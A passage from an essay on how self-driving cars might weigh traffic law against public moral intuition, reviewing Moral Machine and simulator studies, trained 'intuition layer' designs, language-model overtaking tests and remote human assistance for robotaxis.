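The commercial side of this argument is out of date. Robotaxi passengers buy a ride rather than a car, and many ride without knowing how the software weighs their safety against a pedestrian's. Answers to a 2015 survey about buying cars may be a poor guide to what people will accept.

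The inconsistency itself is a bigger problem for an intuition layer. In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021) asked people to judge crashes as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. In four experiments, the preferred action depended strongly on the role. People leaned towards protecting themselves even when the other choice would clearly save more lives, although they gave more weight to the number of lives saved as more lives were at stake. A layer trained on passengers' judgements would therefore make a car behave differently from one trained on pedestrians' judgements. *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* mentions a possible remedy: having each person consider the situation from both positions before answering.

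### The Moral Machine

The best-known study of people's moral judgements on driving is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by visitors from 233 countries and territories.

In each session, a visitor saw 13 crashes and clicked on the outcome he or she preferred for each. In one example, the car's brakes have failed, and it can either stay on course and kill three elderly people crossing against the signal or swerve and kill the man, woman and boy inside it. The website varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age, sex and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

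Several factors usually changed at once, so Awad and colleagues used conjoint analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much each factor changes a character's chance of survival, averaged over the other factors. The chance of survival was 0.49 higher for young characters than for old ones, so visitors saved the young in roughly three out of four such choices. The three strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

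*Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* reports that the preference for sparing people who cross legally came fourth. Of the results, this one bears most directly on law and morals. The preference, which Awad and colleagues describe as moderate, was stronger in richer countries and in those with a stronger rule of law. The researchers suggest that people elsewhere are more tolerant of jaywalkers because they see more rule-breaking and less punishment for it.

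The Munich planner's discount for people who cause their own danger therefore has some public support. But if its designers set the discount by local opinion, it would be hard to justify to jaywalkers, who would get less protection in countries with strong institutions than in countries with weak ones.

Awad and colleagues also sorted 130 countries by their pattern of answers and found three groups. The Western group contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern group includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern group consists mainly of Latin America, France and places with French influence. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern group and much stronger in the Southern one. In countries with more economic inequality, people were more inclined to save characters of high social status.

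Differences between individuals were smaller. Nearly 493,000 visitors gave details such as their age, income, politics and religion, and none of these characteristics reversed any of the nine preferences. This agreement supports an intuition layer, but it settles a case only when the options differ in a single factor. If a car must hit either one child or two pensioners, the answer depends on how strongly people prefer sparing the young compared with sparing more lives, and the strengths of these preferences vary between countries.

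The visitors were not a representative sample, since they had chosen to play. They also knew everybody's age and who would die, which no car can know. Azim Shariff, who worked on both projects, responded to the charge of unrealism by describing a "statistical trolley problem" to Inside Science. A car's position in its lane seems morally trivial on any one trip, but over billions of trips it affects whether more cyclists or more passengers die. He is right that this trade-off exists, but people's choices about whom to kill don't necessarily show how much room they think a car should leave a cyclist.

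### Asking the question differently

The Moral Machine gave visitors no option to treat people equally. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how cars should be programmed to choose between two groups, and gave about half of them the extra option of treating both groups' lives equally. When the choice was between men and women, 87.7 per cent of those without the extra option saved the women, while 97.9 per cent of those with it chose equal treatment.

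In a reply published with the criticism, Awad and colleagues pointed out that the word "kill" appeared in the first two options but not in the third. They suggested that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe equal treatment just as accurately. Bigman and Gray had already tested a version that mentioned killing with 843 Americans. In it, the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Most people still wanted cars to ignore sex (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8) and social status (84.7). But on half of the questions, support for equal treatment was at least 16 percentage points lower than with the original wording.

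Lawfulness was the exception. Even when respondents could choose to ignore it, 53.1 per cent wanted the car to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it. Another change of wording could easily remove such a narrow majority.

Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who had set a slider for each factor after playing, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Most still favoured saving more lives, the young and those crossing legally, but the preference for high-status people seen in their earlier choices disappeared. Software trained on those choices would have learned a class bias that most of these visitors rejected when it was stated explicitly. It might also have broken Germany's ban on weighing personal characteristics.

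The two methods give conflicting results on age, since about 80 per cent of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted children and the elderly treated equally. The public may have no settled opinion for a layer to learn.

Results also depend on the scenarios a study uses. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* describes a survey in which people wanted the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop by default, whether or not this produced the best outcome. The Moral Machine could not detect that preference because its cars had no working brakes. The traffic code usually requires braking in lane too, so public intuition and the law agree here.

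### Judgements at the wheel

People might act differently when they are driving. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, put 189 people in a virtual-reality simulator. Each drove a car towards human figures in two lanes and had to choose which lane to take.

With one adult in one lane and two in the other, 182 of the 189 participants hit the single adult. The result was the same with six adults in the other lane, and nearly the same with four. Studies in moral psychology rarely find more agreement than this, and these results are the best evidence that people share intuitions about simple cases.

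Faulhaber and colleagues then placed the single adult on a pavement and the larger group in the road. German law punishes driving on the pavement, and the researchers expected drivers to protect someone standing there. Most drove onto it anyway and hit that person. The rule that best fitted their behaviour was to mount the pavement if doing so would save three or more people. The drivers were also consistent, since changing 2.56 per cent of their decisions would have made every driver follow a fixed threshold.

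A software layer that copied these drivers' judgements would be consistent, but it would not give uninvolved people the protection that Germany's ethics commission and D'Amato and colleagues both insist on. Consistent intuitions do not resolve a conflict with the law if they only support one side of it.

The simulator study also tested self-sacrifice by making drivers choose between hitting a group and driving off a cliff. A threshold of five lives for self-sacrifice best fitted their decisions, though about half were willing to drive off the cliff to save even the smallest group. This is closer to what Bonnefon's participants called moral than to what they wanted to buy. But driving off a virtual cliff puts no one in danger, and some of the drivers said afterwards that the car had seemed too slow to kill anyone.

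Unlike Faulhaber and colleagues, Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019) compared people's stated opinions with their decisions in a simulator, in *How does the method change what we measure?*. In two studies with six conditions, they varied the use of virtual reality, the level of abstraction and the time available. The method had no strong influence on people's decisions. People's stated choices in a crash therefore seem to be a fair guide to what they do in a simulator, though nobody can run the experiment on a real road.

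### Ordinary driving

De Freitas, Censi (who helped to invent rulebooks) and colleagues argue in *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles* (2021) that dilemmas have been of limited use to engineers and lawyers. They want cars to be tested on driving common sense as well as the rules of the road. They reason that an examiner who passes a human driver presumes the driver has the common sense to handle situations the test left out, but nobody can presume this of software. Such a test might put a robotaxi behind a double-parked van, vary how much of the opposite lane it can see, and check when it pulls out to pass.

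*Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* (2026) makes a similar case from virtue ethics, which judges acts by the character they express. It argues that cars should learn to behave as if they had a good driver's practical wisdom (*phronesis* in Greek), especially now that end-to-end systems learn by copying behaviour. Both proposals require people to agree to some extent on what a sensible driver does.

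Veljko Dubljević and his colleagues have tested for that agreement using their agent-deed-consequence model. Under this model, people judge an event by the person's character and intentions, whether the act follows the rules, and the outcome. In one story, a parent driving a child to school comes to a yellow light. The parent is either caring or abusive, either stops or speeds up to beat the red, and either gets the child to school on time or has a minor crash. In another, a man taking a cat to the vet either obeys or ignores a stop sign.

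In *Morality on the road*, Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025) gave 274 philosophers written versions of these stories and asked them to rate the driver's conduct from 1 to 10. Good character, obeying the rule and a good outcome each raised the rating. The philosophers' preferred moral theory made no detectable difference to how much weight they gave each factor.

In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 457 professional ethicists. About half read the stories and the rest watched them as computer-animated clips. In a second study, 146 students watched clips of these stories and three others on a 360-degree screen. The table shows the change in the average rating. For the students, it uses ratings of what they themselves found acceptable, not what they thought society would accept.

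| Change in the story | Ethicists, text | Ethicists, video | Students, 360-degree video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good driver instead of bad | +1.06 | +3.72 | +3.27 |
| Rule kept instead of broken | −1.37 | +1.66 | +0.88 |
| No collision instead of a collision | +1.97 | +0.13 | +0.73 |

The middle row shows the worst result for an intuition layer in any of these studies. Ethicists who read about a driver rated the conduct higher when the driver broke a traffic rule than when the driver kept it, while ethicists who watched the same events rated it higher when the driver kept the rule. A year earlier, the written stories had also produced higher ratings for keeping the rule. Cecchini and colleagues say they have no compelling explanation, though readers may have seen an offence such as passing a stop sign as trivial compared with the driver's character and the outcome of the trip. A developer who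 collected judgements about written stories could teach a car that breaking minor rules is slightly better than keeping them.

The driver's character had the largest effect overall, but partly because the stories described it so crudely. It's also unclear how this effect would apply to an ADS, since every driver in the stories was human. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that people may infer character from driving style, such as gentle braking or courtesy at junctions.

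The researchers are more encouraged that ethicists with different theories responded in much the same way, which they think makes it feasible to base software on shared judgements. That conclusion goes a little too far, because averages can be similar across three schools of thought even when people within each school disagree a lot. The judgements used to test *ScenicRules* are more direct evidence because they show how often individuals differ from the majority. The typical participant did so about one time in six.

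### What the experts disagreed about

The interviews by Suryana and colleagues cover the situation most like the van example. Most of the 18 specialists who discussed the cyclist at the double yellow line were academics, and the rest worked in industry. Only the legal specialist wanted the car to stay behind the cyclist. This finding is weaker than it sounds, because the interviewers had asked what the car would do, and only some of the specialists volunteered a view on what it should do.

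Their reasons also show that a verdict can depend on unstated assumptions. One specialist expected the car to overtake because British law allows it when a cyclist is riding slowly enough. Several assumed that a frustrated human would take the wheel, which a robotaxi passenger cannot do. Some thought it safer to stay behind because of the risk of overtaking, while others thought it safer to overtake because staying behind would disrupt traffic.

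One specialist thought that a car should match the speed of traffic, even above the limit, when keeping to the limit would add risk, but that it should obey the law at roundabouts where local drivers ignore it. An intuition layer would be for judgements like these, which many people would find sensible but which would be difficult to produce with a written rule.

Suryana and colleagues draw three guidelines from the interviews. Safety always comes first. If strict compliance conflicts with legitimate aims such as comfort or efficiency, the car should do what is practical, provided it remains fully safe. Otherwise it should obey the law, with tightly limited exceptions. Under these guidelines, a robotaxi would pass the van if it could see that the opposite lane was empty. When the van hides part of that lane, crossing into it is never fully safe, and the guidelines don't specify how much risk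 is acceptable.

### Whether a popular rule is a right one

Even consistent moral intuitions could be wrong. Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, concluded that ethical models for self-driving cars should aim to match human decisions made in the same context. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, objects that this treats survey data as a stand-in for moral facts. Software that scores well against the Moral Machine's data agrees with the average visitor to the site, but that doesn't mean it acts ethically. LaCroix also cites Etienne's objection that this approach replaces fairness with social acceptability, and that opinions on such dilemmas may change quickly.

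Bigman and Gray imagine a version of the Moral Machine that makes people choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might well reveal a racial bias, but that would not show that the public wants self-driving cars to discriminate by race.

Differences between countries make the problem harder. *The Relativistic Car* explains that a moral relativist can accept that the same manoeuvre is right in one culture and wrong in another if their dominant beliefs differ. A universalist has to say that one of the cultures is mistaken. A manufacturer that changes its cars' behaviour from country to country is acting as a relativist, even if unintentionally.

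The reply is that rules for public roads need public consent as well as good arguments. Awad and colleagues accept that public preferences should not necessarily be the main basis for policy. But they argue that ethicists' work would be useless if citizens disagreed with it and refused to use the cars or share the road with them. If the public has no say, the decision passes to unelected engineers at a few companies rather than to moral philosophers, and the engineers' preferences are no more likely to be right than the public's.

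*Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice* proposes combining the two positions by treating public attitudes as one input to a deliberation that also tests them against ethical principles, and revises whichever fits worst. That seems better than leaving the decision entirely to a public vote or to ethicists. The public would decide how many minutes of delay justify a small risk to an oncoming driver, a trade-off on which reasonable people differ, but a preference for people of high status would be rejected.

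Developers could take similar care before training anything. They could show people the van scene in text and on video, and from the viewpoints of the passenger, the oncoming driver and the driver stuck behind. If people want the robotaxi to cross in every version, the intuition is probably reliable enough to use. If their answer changes with the format or viewpoint, the car should wait until someone with the authority to decide has done so.

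## Software trained to judge as people do

Developers could write a judgement that people share into the car as a rule, such as that a robotaxi should go round a double-parked van when the road ahead is visibly clear. Alternatively, they could use a trained intuition layer, which is software that learns from many such judgements and applies them to cases nobody wrote down. The complete layer is still only a rough design, though most of its parts exist in some form.

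### From trigger to log

The sketch has five parts.

1. The trigger compares a legal check with a moral score for each of the planner's candidate paths. If both favour the same path, the car takes it without consulting the layer.
2. The input consists of the camera images, the objects the car has detected, the candidate paths, the risk of each path and the rules it would break.
3. The output is a ranking of the paths, with a veto on any that people would reject outright. The layer cannot invent a path or steer.
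4. The limit is a separate program that deletes any path with a risk above a fixed ceiling, and any path that breaks a clear rule without permission from the authorities. It runs after the layer, so no ranking can bring a deleted path back.
5. The log stores the input, the ranking, the path taken and the software version.

If the layer doesn't answer in time, the car takes the best lawful path. The layer has no role in emergencies.

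Suppose the robotaxi meets the van in a state that lets drivers cross the line for an "obstruction". The planner offers three paths: wait, cross now, or edge left as far as the line to see past the van. The legal check accepts waiting and edging but returns "unclear" for crossing, while crossing has the best moral score because of the delay to everyone behind. This triggers a consultation of the layer, which ranks edging first, then crossing, then waiting. To use invented figures, the limit allows at most a 1 per cent risk of meeting an oncoming car, and crossing carries a 2 per cent risk because part of the road is hidden, so the limit rules out crossing for now. The car edges left and sees more of the road, which lowers the risk to 0.4 per cent. At the next consultation the layer ranks crossing first, and the car goes round the van. In California the limit would rule out crossing at any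 level of risk, and the car would edge left and wait.

Planners that propose several paths already exist, as do programs that reject unsafe ones, and the Munich planner calculates something like a moral score. The legal check is less reliable because, as Jian and colleagues warn, a search of traffic law can return the wrong provision. That error could stop the trigger from firing.

In *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) in Delft simulated a car behind a slow cyclist on a road where it may not use the opposite lane. A supervising program continually scores the car's behaviour from three points of view, each on a scale of 0 to 1. The policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane, the cyclist wants space, and the driver wants to make progress. If any score drops below 0.7, the planner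 must look for a new path, and in that search it may apply a smaller penalty for using the forbidden lane.

The driver's score stays at 1 for the first ten seconds spent close behind the cyclist. From then on, the score at t seconds is e^(−0.2(t − 10)), which falls below 0.7 after about 11.8 seconds. In the simulation, the car then overtook and finished its route in 18 seconds, compared with 35 without the supervisor.

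With these settings, a robotaxi would start looking for a way round the van after about 12 seconds, which seems reasonable. It would also look for a way round a car stopped at a red light, unless somebody added an exception. The policymaker's score falls below 0.7 once the robotaxi is about 1.8 metres over the line, so overtaking can set off another search. Suryana and colleagues accept that their program detects a conflict between reasons without settling it. The training would be meant to teach the software to settle such conflicts.

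A trigger that relies on disagreement between the legal check and the moral score also misses errors they share, such as mistaking the van for the end of a queue.

### What each kind of training absorbs

The simplest method is imitation. Developers record drivers and adjust a neural network until its steering and speed match theirs. The network also learns their speeding, because it cannot distinguish a habit from a considered choice. Many people who drive at 38 mph in a 30 mph zone would agree that drivers shouldn't do so.

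Inverse reinforcement learning also starts from recordings, but it infers a cost function under which the recorded driving would be the best choice. Suppose drivers spend six seconds over a solid line to pass a van whenever they expect to wait more than 30 seconds, and otherwise wait. The method would infer a cost function that gives one second over the line the same weight as five seconds of delay. The earlier rulebook example needed a similar figure and assumed 20. An engineer can read such a figure and dispute it, which is much harder with a network that only copies recorded driving.

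This still describes how drivers behave, though, and the recordings don't show whether they crossed because they thought it right or because no police were about. The same method applied to speed would show that drivers give little weight to the limit.

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Waymo dataset of 4,021 short recordings of rare scenes, such as furniture or animals in the road, which make up less than 0.03 per cent of driving. Expert raters scored three possible five-second paths from 0 to 10, and Waymo has released the ratings for 479 of the recordings. Software scores well if it plans a path close to one the raters rated highly. The researchers wanted this measure partly because an existing one heavily penalises leaving the road, even when a car might reasonably do so to avoid an emergency.

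This is much closer to what an intuition layer needs. But a single score out of ten combines safety, legality and progress. If a rater gives 9 to a path that crosses a solid line, she may have thought the breach was justified, or she may not have noticed the line. A developer training an intuition layer would have to ask raters about the breach separately.

Raters can also compare two paths instead of marking each one. The software then learns a reward R for every path, so that the probability of a person preferring path A to path B is:

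P = 1 / ( 1 + e^(−(R_A − R_B)) )

If three out of four raters prefer crossing to waiting, crossing gets a reward 1.1 higher than waiting. The planner can use the learned reward in place of a hand-written score.

Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, tried this with 200 invented crashes that braking could not prevent. The software could hold its course, swerve left or swerve right, and the researchers counted the choice that hurt the fewest pedestrians as correct. Software trained without human comparisons reached 90.3 per cent accuracy. When the reward learned from human comparisons made up 70 per cent of the training signal, accuracy was 42.5 per cent, and in about half of the scenarios the software chose self-sacrifice over the correct answer. Mbrice and colleagues conclude that it had learned ethics as people practise it rather than as philosophers define it.

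That reads too much into the result. There were only two raters, both from a college population. The software also never swerved left, which was the correct answer in half of the scenarios, so a program that always swerved left would have scored about 50 per cent. It did swerve right, and admiration for self-sacrifice would not explain a preference for one side. Much of the failure probably came from poor learning on too little data.

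The experiment does show that a developer must decide what the ratings are for. If the aim is to minimise casualties, programming that directly is easier, and asking people makes sense only if the developer gives some weight to their disagreement with the formula. *Aligning artificial intelligence with moral intuitions* (2024) recommends aligning AI with a limited set of reliable moral intuitions. A developer who followed that advice might train the layer on judgements about how long to wait behind a van and exclude judgements about whom to hit.

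### A driving model trained on the Highway Code

A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and text into driving actions, often with a written explanation. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that developers train it on driving logs with added language. It usually builds on a general model already trained on a vast amount of text, so it might recognise a funeral procession even if the driving data didn't include one.

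In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) tested whether feedback based on the UK Highway Code improves on imitation. They first trained a small vision–language–action model to copy an automated "expert" driver, using about 20,000 images from the driving simulator CARLA. They then coded three checks: suiting speed to the conditions (Rule 125), keeping a safe distance (Rule 126), and giving way to pedestrians and cyclists in certain situations (from the Code's hierarchy of road users).

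For each image the model proposed four actions. A second model identified features of the scene, such as a wet road, and a logic program projected the car's motion a moment ahead and checked it against the rules. Each action received this reward:

reward = average rule score + 0.05 × share of rules kept − ‖a − a*‖²

The rule score is +1 for each applicable rule kept and −1 for each one broken. The last term is the squared difference between the proposed action a and the expert's action a*. Training then raised the probability of the best-scoring actions in each group.

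On about 3,600 new images, the pass rate rose from 92.9 per cent after imitation alone to 97.6 per cent with the best training method. The gains varied widely between rules. After imitation alone, the model never slowed down when it had to give way, and it kept to a safe speed on ice only 43.6 per cent of the time. After training with the rules, it passed both checks every time. The score for following distance barely improved, from 0.75 to 0.80 on a scale where −1 means always breaking the rule and 1 means always keeping it.

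Dagda and colleagues attribute the failure on ice to the demonstrations, which did not always comply with the rules themselves.

The test used still images from a simulator, and the researchers scored the model with the same coded rules during and after training. The results therefore show that it learned their definition of "safe speed", including their thresholds. The reward also gave no credit for finishing the journey. The most compliant version braked on straight roads more often than two others trained with the same rules, and this kind of training would give a car little incentive to pass the van. When the researchers left the give-way check out of the reward, breaches of that rule rose from zero to 6.1 per cent, so learning the other two rules was not enough to teach it. This is a reason to doubt that a model will extend a few rules to unfamiliar scenes.

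Above all, the experiment taught a model to keep rules. An intuition layer would have to learn when to break one.

### Asking a language model whether to cross

Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing that in *CARE-Drive*. They showed three versions of GPT-4.1 a simulated car that had followed a cyclist for 24 seconds on a road with double solid lines and an empty opposite lane. Each version had to choose between staying behind and overtaking.

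When given only a description of the task, no version of the model overtook in any of 30 runs, even when told to reason step by step. The researchers then added 13 kinds of reason, including safety, legality, comfort and fairness, from their earlier interviews with specialists, and told the model to put avoiding physical harm first. The largest version then overtook in 20 of 30 runs, and in all 30 when also told to reason step by step. The smallest version never overtook in more than 11.

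So the model followed the law literally by default, and a page of general reasons was enough to change its decisions without retraining. But those decisions were not stable. The table shows how often the largest version overtook when it had to explore both options before choosing.

| Scene | A few sentences of explanation | Unlimited explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite lane empty | 97% | 77% |
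| Oncoming car, 8.5 seconds from collision | 0% | 93% |
| Opposite lane empty, vehicle waiting behind | 3% | 40% |

When a car was oncoming, changing the permitted length of the explanation reversed the model's decision. Suryana and colleagues treat the 93 per cent as agreement with the specialists, but the specialists had considered a road with an empty opposite lane. The researchers also chose this style of prompt partly because it led the model to overtake more often, so the model's agreement with the specialists is not independent evidence of good judgement.

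They then varied the scene with the oncoming car. The model overtook more often when it had more time before a collision and less often when the passenger was in a hurry. The time already spent behind the cyclist made no clear difference. A vehicle waiting behind made overtaking more likely in this scene but less likely in the table. A person might have reasons for treating the two cases differently, but a developer would want to know those reasons before putting the model in a fleet.

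Short answers took about 4 to 6 seconds and long ones 17 to 20. These times are fast enough behind a parked van but too slow in an emergency. In a driving simulation, the researchers requested short answers and asked each question twice, then a third time if the first two answers differed. Taking the majority answer reduces random variation, but it cannot correct a bias that the prompt introduces into every answer.

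Newer models may well be steadier than GPT-4.1. For speed, a developer could have a large model or human raters judge many scenes in advance, then train a small scoring network on the results. The reward network in *The Ethical Decision Head* needs only 45 numbers as input. However, a small network can respond only to what those numbers describe, and unusual scenes tend to involve features that nobody thought to include.

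Other tests of machine ethics are further from ordinary driving. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which language models were given up to 10,000 crash dilemmas in the style of the Moral Machine. The researchers measured how far each model's nine preferences were from the human average. LaCroix's objection to treating the Moral Machine's data as a standard of ethics applies to this measure too.

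### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An investigator who finds "crossed because the van was parked and the road was clear" in a robotaxi's log needs to know whether those facts produced the decision, and often they may not have. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports that removing the written reasoning from driving models hardly changed their planning scores, while removing information about the car's motion and route lowered them sharply.

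*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models understand why a car acts as it does. In one example, a car drives on because the light is green. A pedestrian near the crossing has no effect yet but would if she stepped out, and a parked car on the shoulder is irrelevant. The paper contains 7,285 questions of this kind about real scenes. The best of 13 models answered 70.6 per cent correctly, while guessing would have scored 45.8 per cent. The models were weakest at explaining what would have to change for their answer to change, which is much of what a driver behind a double-parked van has to think about.

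A model's score on the questions was almost unrelated to how accurately it planned a path. In one scene, the researchers also replaced the reasoning of Alpamayo 1.5, a VLA from Nvidia, with texts that called for incompatible manoeuvres, but its planned path did not change.

That was a single scene, and later work on the same model suggests the opposite. Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, ran Alpamayo 1.5 through 300 simulated drives. It passed 252 with its reasoning and 243 without, and had 13 at-fault collisions compared with 21. Each drive was run only once, so this is only modest evidence that reasoning helps. In one scene, the written reasoning called for a lane change that the road did not allow, and the car followed it off course. When Seo and Joa added a controller that adjusted how strongly the reasoning influenced each step of the plan, the model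 passed 262 drives. With the controller, it also earned 8.14 out of 10 on Waymo's human ratings, the best published score, compared with 7.89 for a VLA trained with inverse reinforcement learning.

The influence of the written reasons therefore seems to vary from scene to scene, and a log that contains only the explanation is weak evidence. The log should also keep the whole input, so that an investigator can rerun the decision with the van's hazard lights off or the solid line removed and see whether the ranking changes.

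It may also be better to keep the judging model separate from the driving model. Alpamayo 1.5 scored 33.7 percentage points lower on the questions in *CausalDriveBench* than the general model that Chembu and colleagues paired it with, which suggests that training it to drive damaged its understanding of scenes. Some of the gap may come from formatting, because the researchers marked unreadable answers as wrong.

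### What is left for the layer to decide

Training a layer on public judgement does not change the law. If the traffic code is clear and nobody is in danger, crossing the line is a breach, no matter how many raters approved of it. The log could make the company's position worse. Suryana and colleagues checked 360 of the explanations in *CARE-Drive*, and every one described crossing the line as illegal. A prosecutor could use a record like that to show that the software had identified the prohibition and crossed anyway to save time. In Britain, it would also be hard to authorise a car under the Automated Vehicles Act if its layer had a general licence to break clear rules.

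The layer's judgements are easier to justify where the traffic code uses a word such as "reasonable", because the considered views of several hundred drivers are some evidence of what reasonable drivers do. A court need not accept that evidence, and the company would still be responsible for the result.

Even there, ranked rules and written exceptions leave the layer less to do than one might expect. If the rules include an exception for stationary obstructions and a limit on risk, deciding what to do about the van takes hardly any moral judgement. The car has to work out whether the van is parked or queuing, which is a question of fact, as is whether a crowd has gathered round an injured person. Models that can interpret a scene are useful for such questions, and developers can check the answers against what was really there, which they cannot do with a moral verdict.

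Some trade-offs would remain, such as how many seconds of delay justify spending one second over the line. But developers could settle that one by asking people once, publishing the figure and putting it in the cost function, where a regulator can see it. The software would then not need a network to judge the trade-off each time the car is behind a van.

That leaves combinations of circumstances that nobody foresaw. They are the best argument for a trained layer, but they are also where it has the least training data and where its behaviour is hardest for developers to predict. Developers could sensibly begin by running the layer without any control over the car and recording what it would have chosen each time the trigger fired. If it repeatedly chose the same breach on the same kind of street, they could take the record to the regulator and ask for a written exception.

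## Human remote assistants as the source of judgement

A trained intuition layer has only been outlined, but companies already use a human version called remote assistance, in which a person at a distance advises the car. D'Amato and colleagues would let developers use remote assistants to interpret vague rules, but most of the examples companies give are more practical, such as working out which lane a row of cones closes.

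### What the car asks and what the person can answer

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven self-driving companies how their remote assistance works. His office published his findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) and also published the companies' replies.

The software starts each exchange with a remote assistant. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), staff respond to specific requests rather than monitoring the cars continuously. Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026) gives an unusual road closure as a reason for one of Aurora's driverless lorries to request help. According to May Mobility's letter, its software requests approval when it proposes something outside its pre-approved behaviour.

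According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the remote assistant sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D model of what the software has detected, and can also rewind the video. If the car is behind the double-parked van, the earlier footage might show the van's driver getting out, which would settle whether the van is parked or queuing.

The possible answers range from a single word to taking over the driving.

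| What the person does | Example |
|---|---|
| Answers a question of fact | Waymo: which lane do these cones close? |
| Approves the car's plan | May Mobility: a manoeuvre outside the pre-approved behaviour |
| Suggests another plan | Motional: two lane changes to get past a blocked pick-up area |
| Draws a path for the car to consider | Waymo: a route for a car in a complicated situation |
| Drives the car | Tesla: at up to 10 mph |

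The companies other than Tesla say that their staff only advise. However, Waymo's US-based team for crashes and other incidents can move a stopped vehicle, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*.

All seven companies told Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. May Mobility's software can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion. Motional's software checks the surroundings again at the moment of the manoeuvre and will not proceed if, for example, an object is in the path.

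If the remote assistant says only that the van is parked, the software can apply whatever rule its developers wrote for obstructions. But if the assistant approves a path over the solid line, the assistant is deciding whether the rule against crossing it should apply.

### Who answers, and how often

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. Half of its remote workforce is in the Philippines. Markey's office found that Waymo was the only one of the seven companies with remote staff overseas, and that it requires them to hold a local driving licence rather than an American one. The office objected that the rules of the road differ between countries. This concern is reasonable because many countries have no equivalent of the American rule against passing a stopped school bus.

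None of the companies would disclose how often their staff step in. May Mobility argued that such figures are not comparable between companies and could mislead. The objection is reasonable, because a company whose cars readily request help may be safer than one whose cars proceed without it in unclear situations. But without the number of requests, outsiders cannot calculate how often the staff's answers are wrong.

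Waymo's figures do at least limit how much time its remote assistants could spend on each ride. Seventy people working round the clock provide 11,760 hours a week. Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week at the time, so its staff could spend less than 1.8 minutes on the average ride even if they were never idle. The true average must be lower, but they could still be answering a short question on most trips.

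Motional disclosed that about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 were about unusual stationary obstacles. By 2026 the share was about 6 per cent, which the company attributes to better lane changes and other ways of avoiding them. A double-parked van is the sort of obstacle that would once have needed a person. Motional also says that paths reviewed by its remote staff can become training data, so the staff may be teaching the software to make judgements they used to make themselves.

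### Five seconds at 35 mph

A car at 35 mph travels 15.6 metres every second. If a remote assistant needs five seconds to take in the scene, decide and reply, the car travels about 78 metres in that time. With the response time and braking used in the earlier examples (0.3 seconds and 8 m/s²), it could have stopped in 20 metres, after a little over two seconds. An emergency such as a pedestrian stepping out would therefore be over before the assistant replied.

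Faster networks would not change this much. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad, so a round trip takes 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, during which the car travels about 5 or 8 metres. It covers the rest of the 78 metres while the human thinks. Markey's report treats the differences in delay as a serious danger and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving unsafe, though it notes that no research has established a dangerous delay for remote assistance. An extra fifth of a second makes almost no difference to a car standing behind a van.

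*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) is a preliminary report on a collision in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. It was published by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. A nine-year-old girl ran out between stopped vehicles near a school. A Waymo with nobody inside, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. A remote assistant could not have answered a question from the car in time to prevent the collision, but one in Novi, Michigan, called the emergency services afterwards and later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police.

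Waymo also describes an example closer to an intuition layer. Its cars do not normally use private driveways, but on a narrow, blocked street a remote assistant can guide a car towards one to make room for a lorry. The assistant sets aside a sensible default because following it would keep everyone stuck.

Remote help can be too slow or too limited even when the car is stationary. During a shooting in Austin, reported in March 2026, a Waymo obstructed the emergency response. An officer got in and drove it into a nearby garage within a minute and a half of arriving, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) presents the incident as evidence of the limits of remote supervision.

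Many cars may also need help at once. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* mentions a San Francisco blackout in which hundreds of Waymo's robotaxis stalled. It does not give the number waiting for a person, but the staffing figures suggest how a queue could form. If 500 cars each needed 30 seconds from one of 70 people, the last would get its answer after about four minutes, which is too long for an ambulance waiting behind it.

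There are no published error rates for remote assistance. Motional says remote assistance has never caused or contributed to a crash or near-miss, but a wrong answer does not always lead to either, and the best-documented one did not.

### The school bus in Austin

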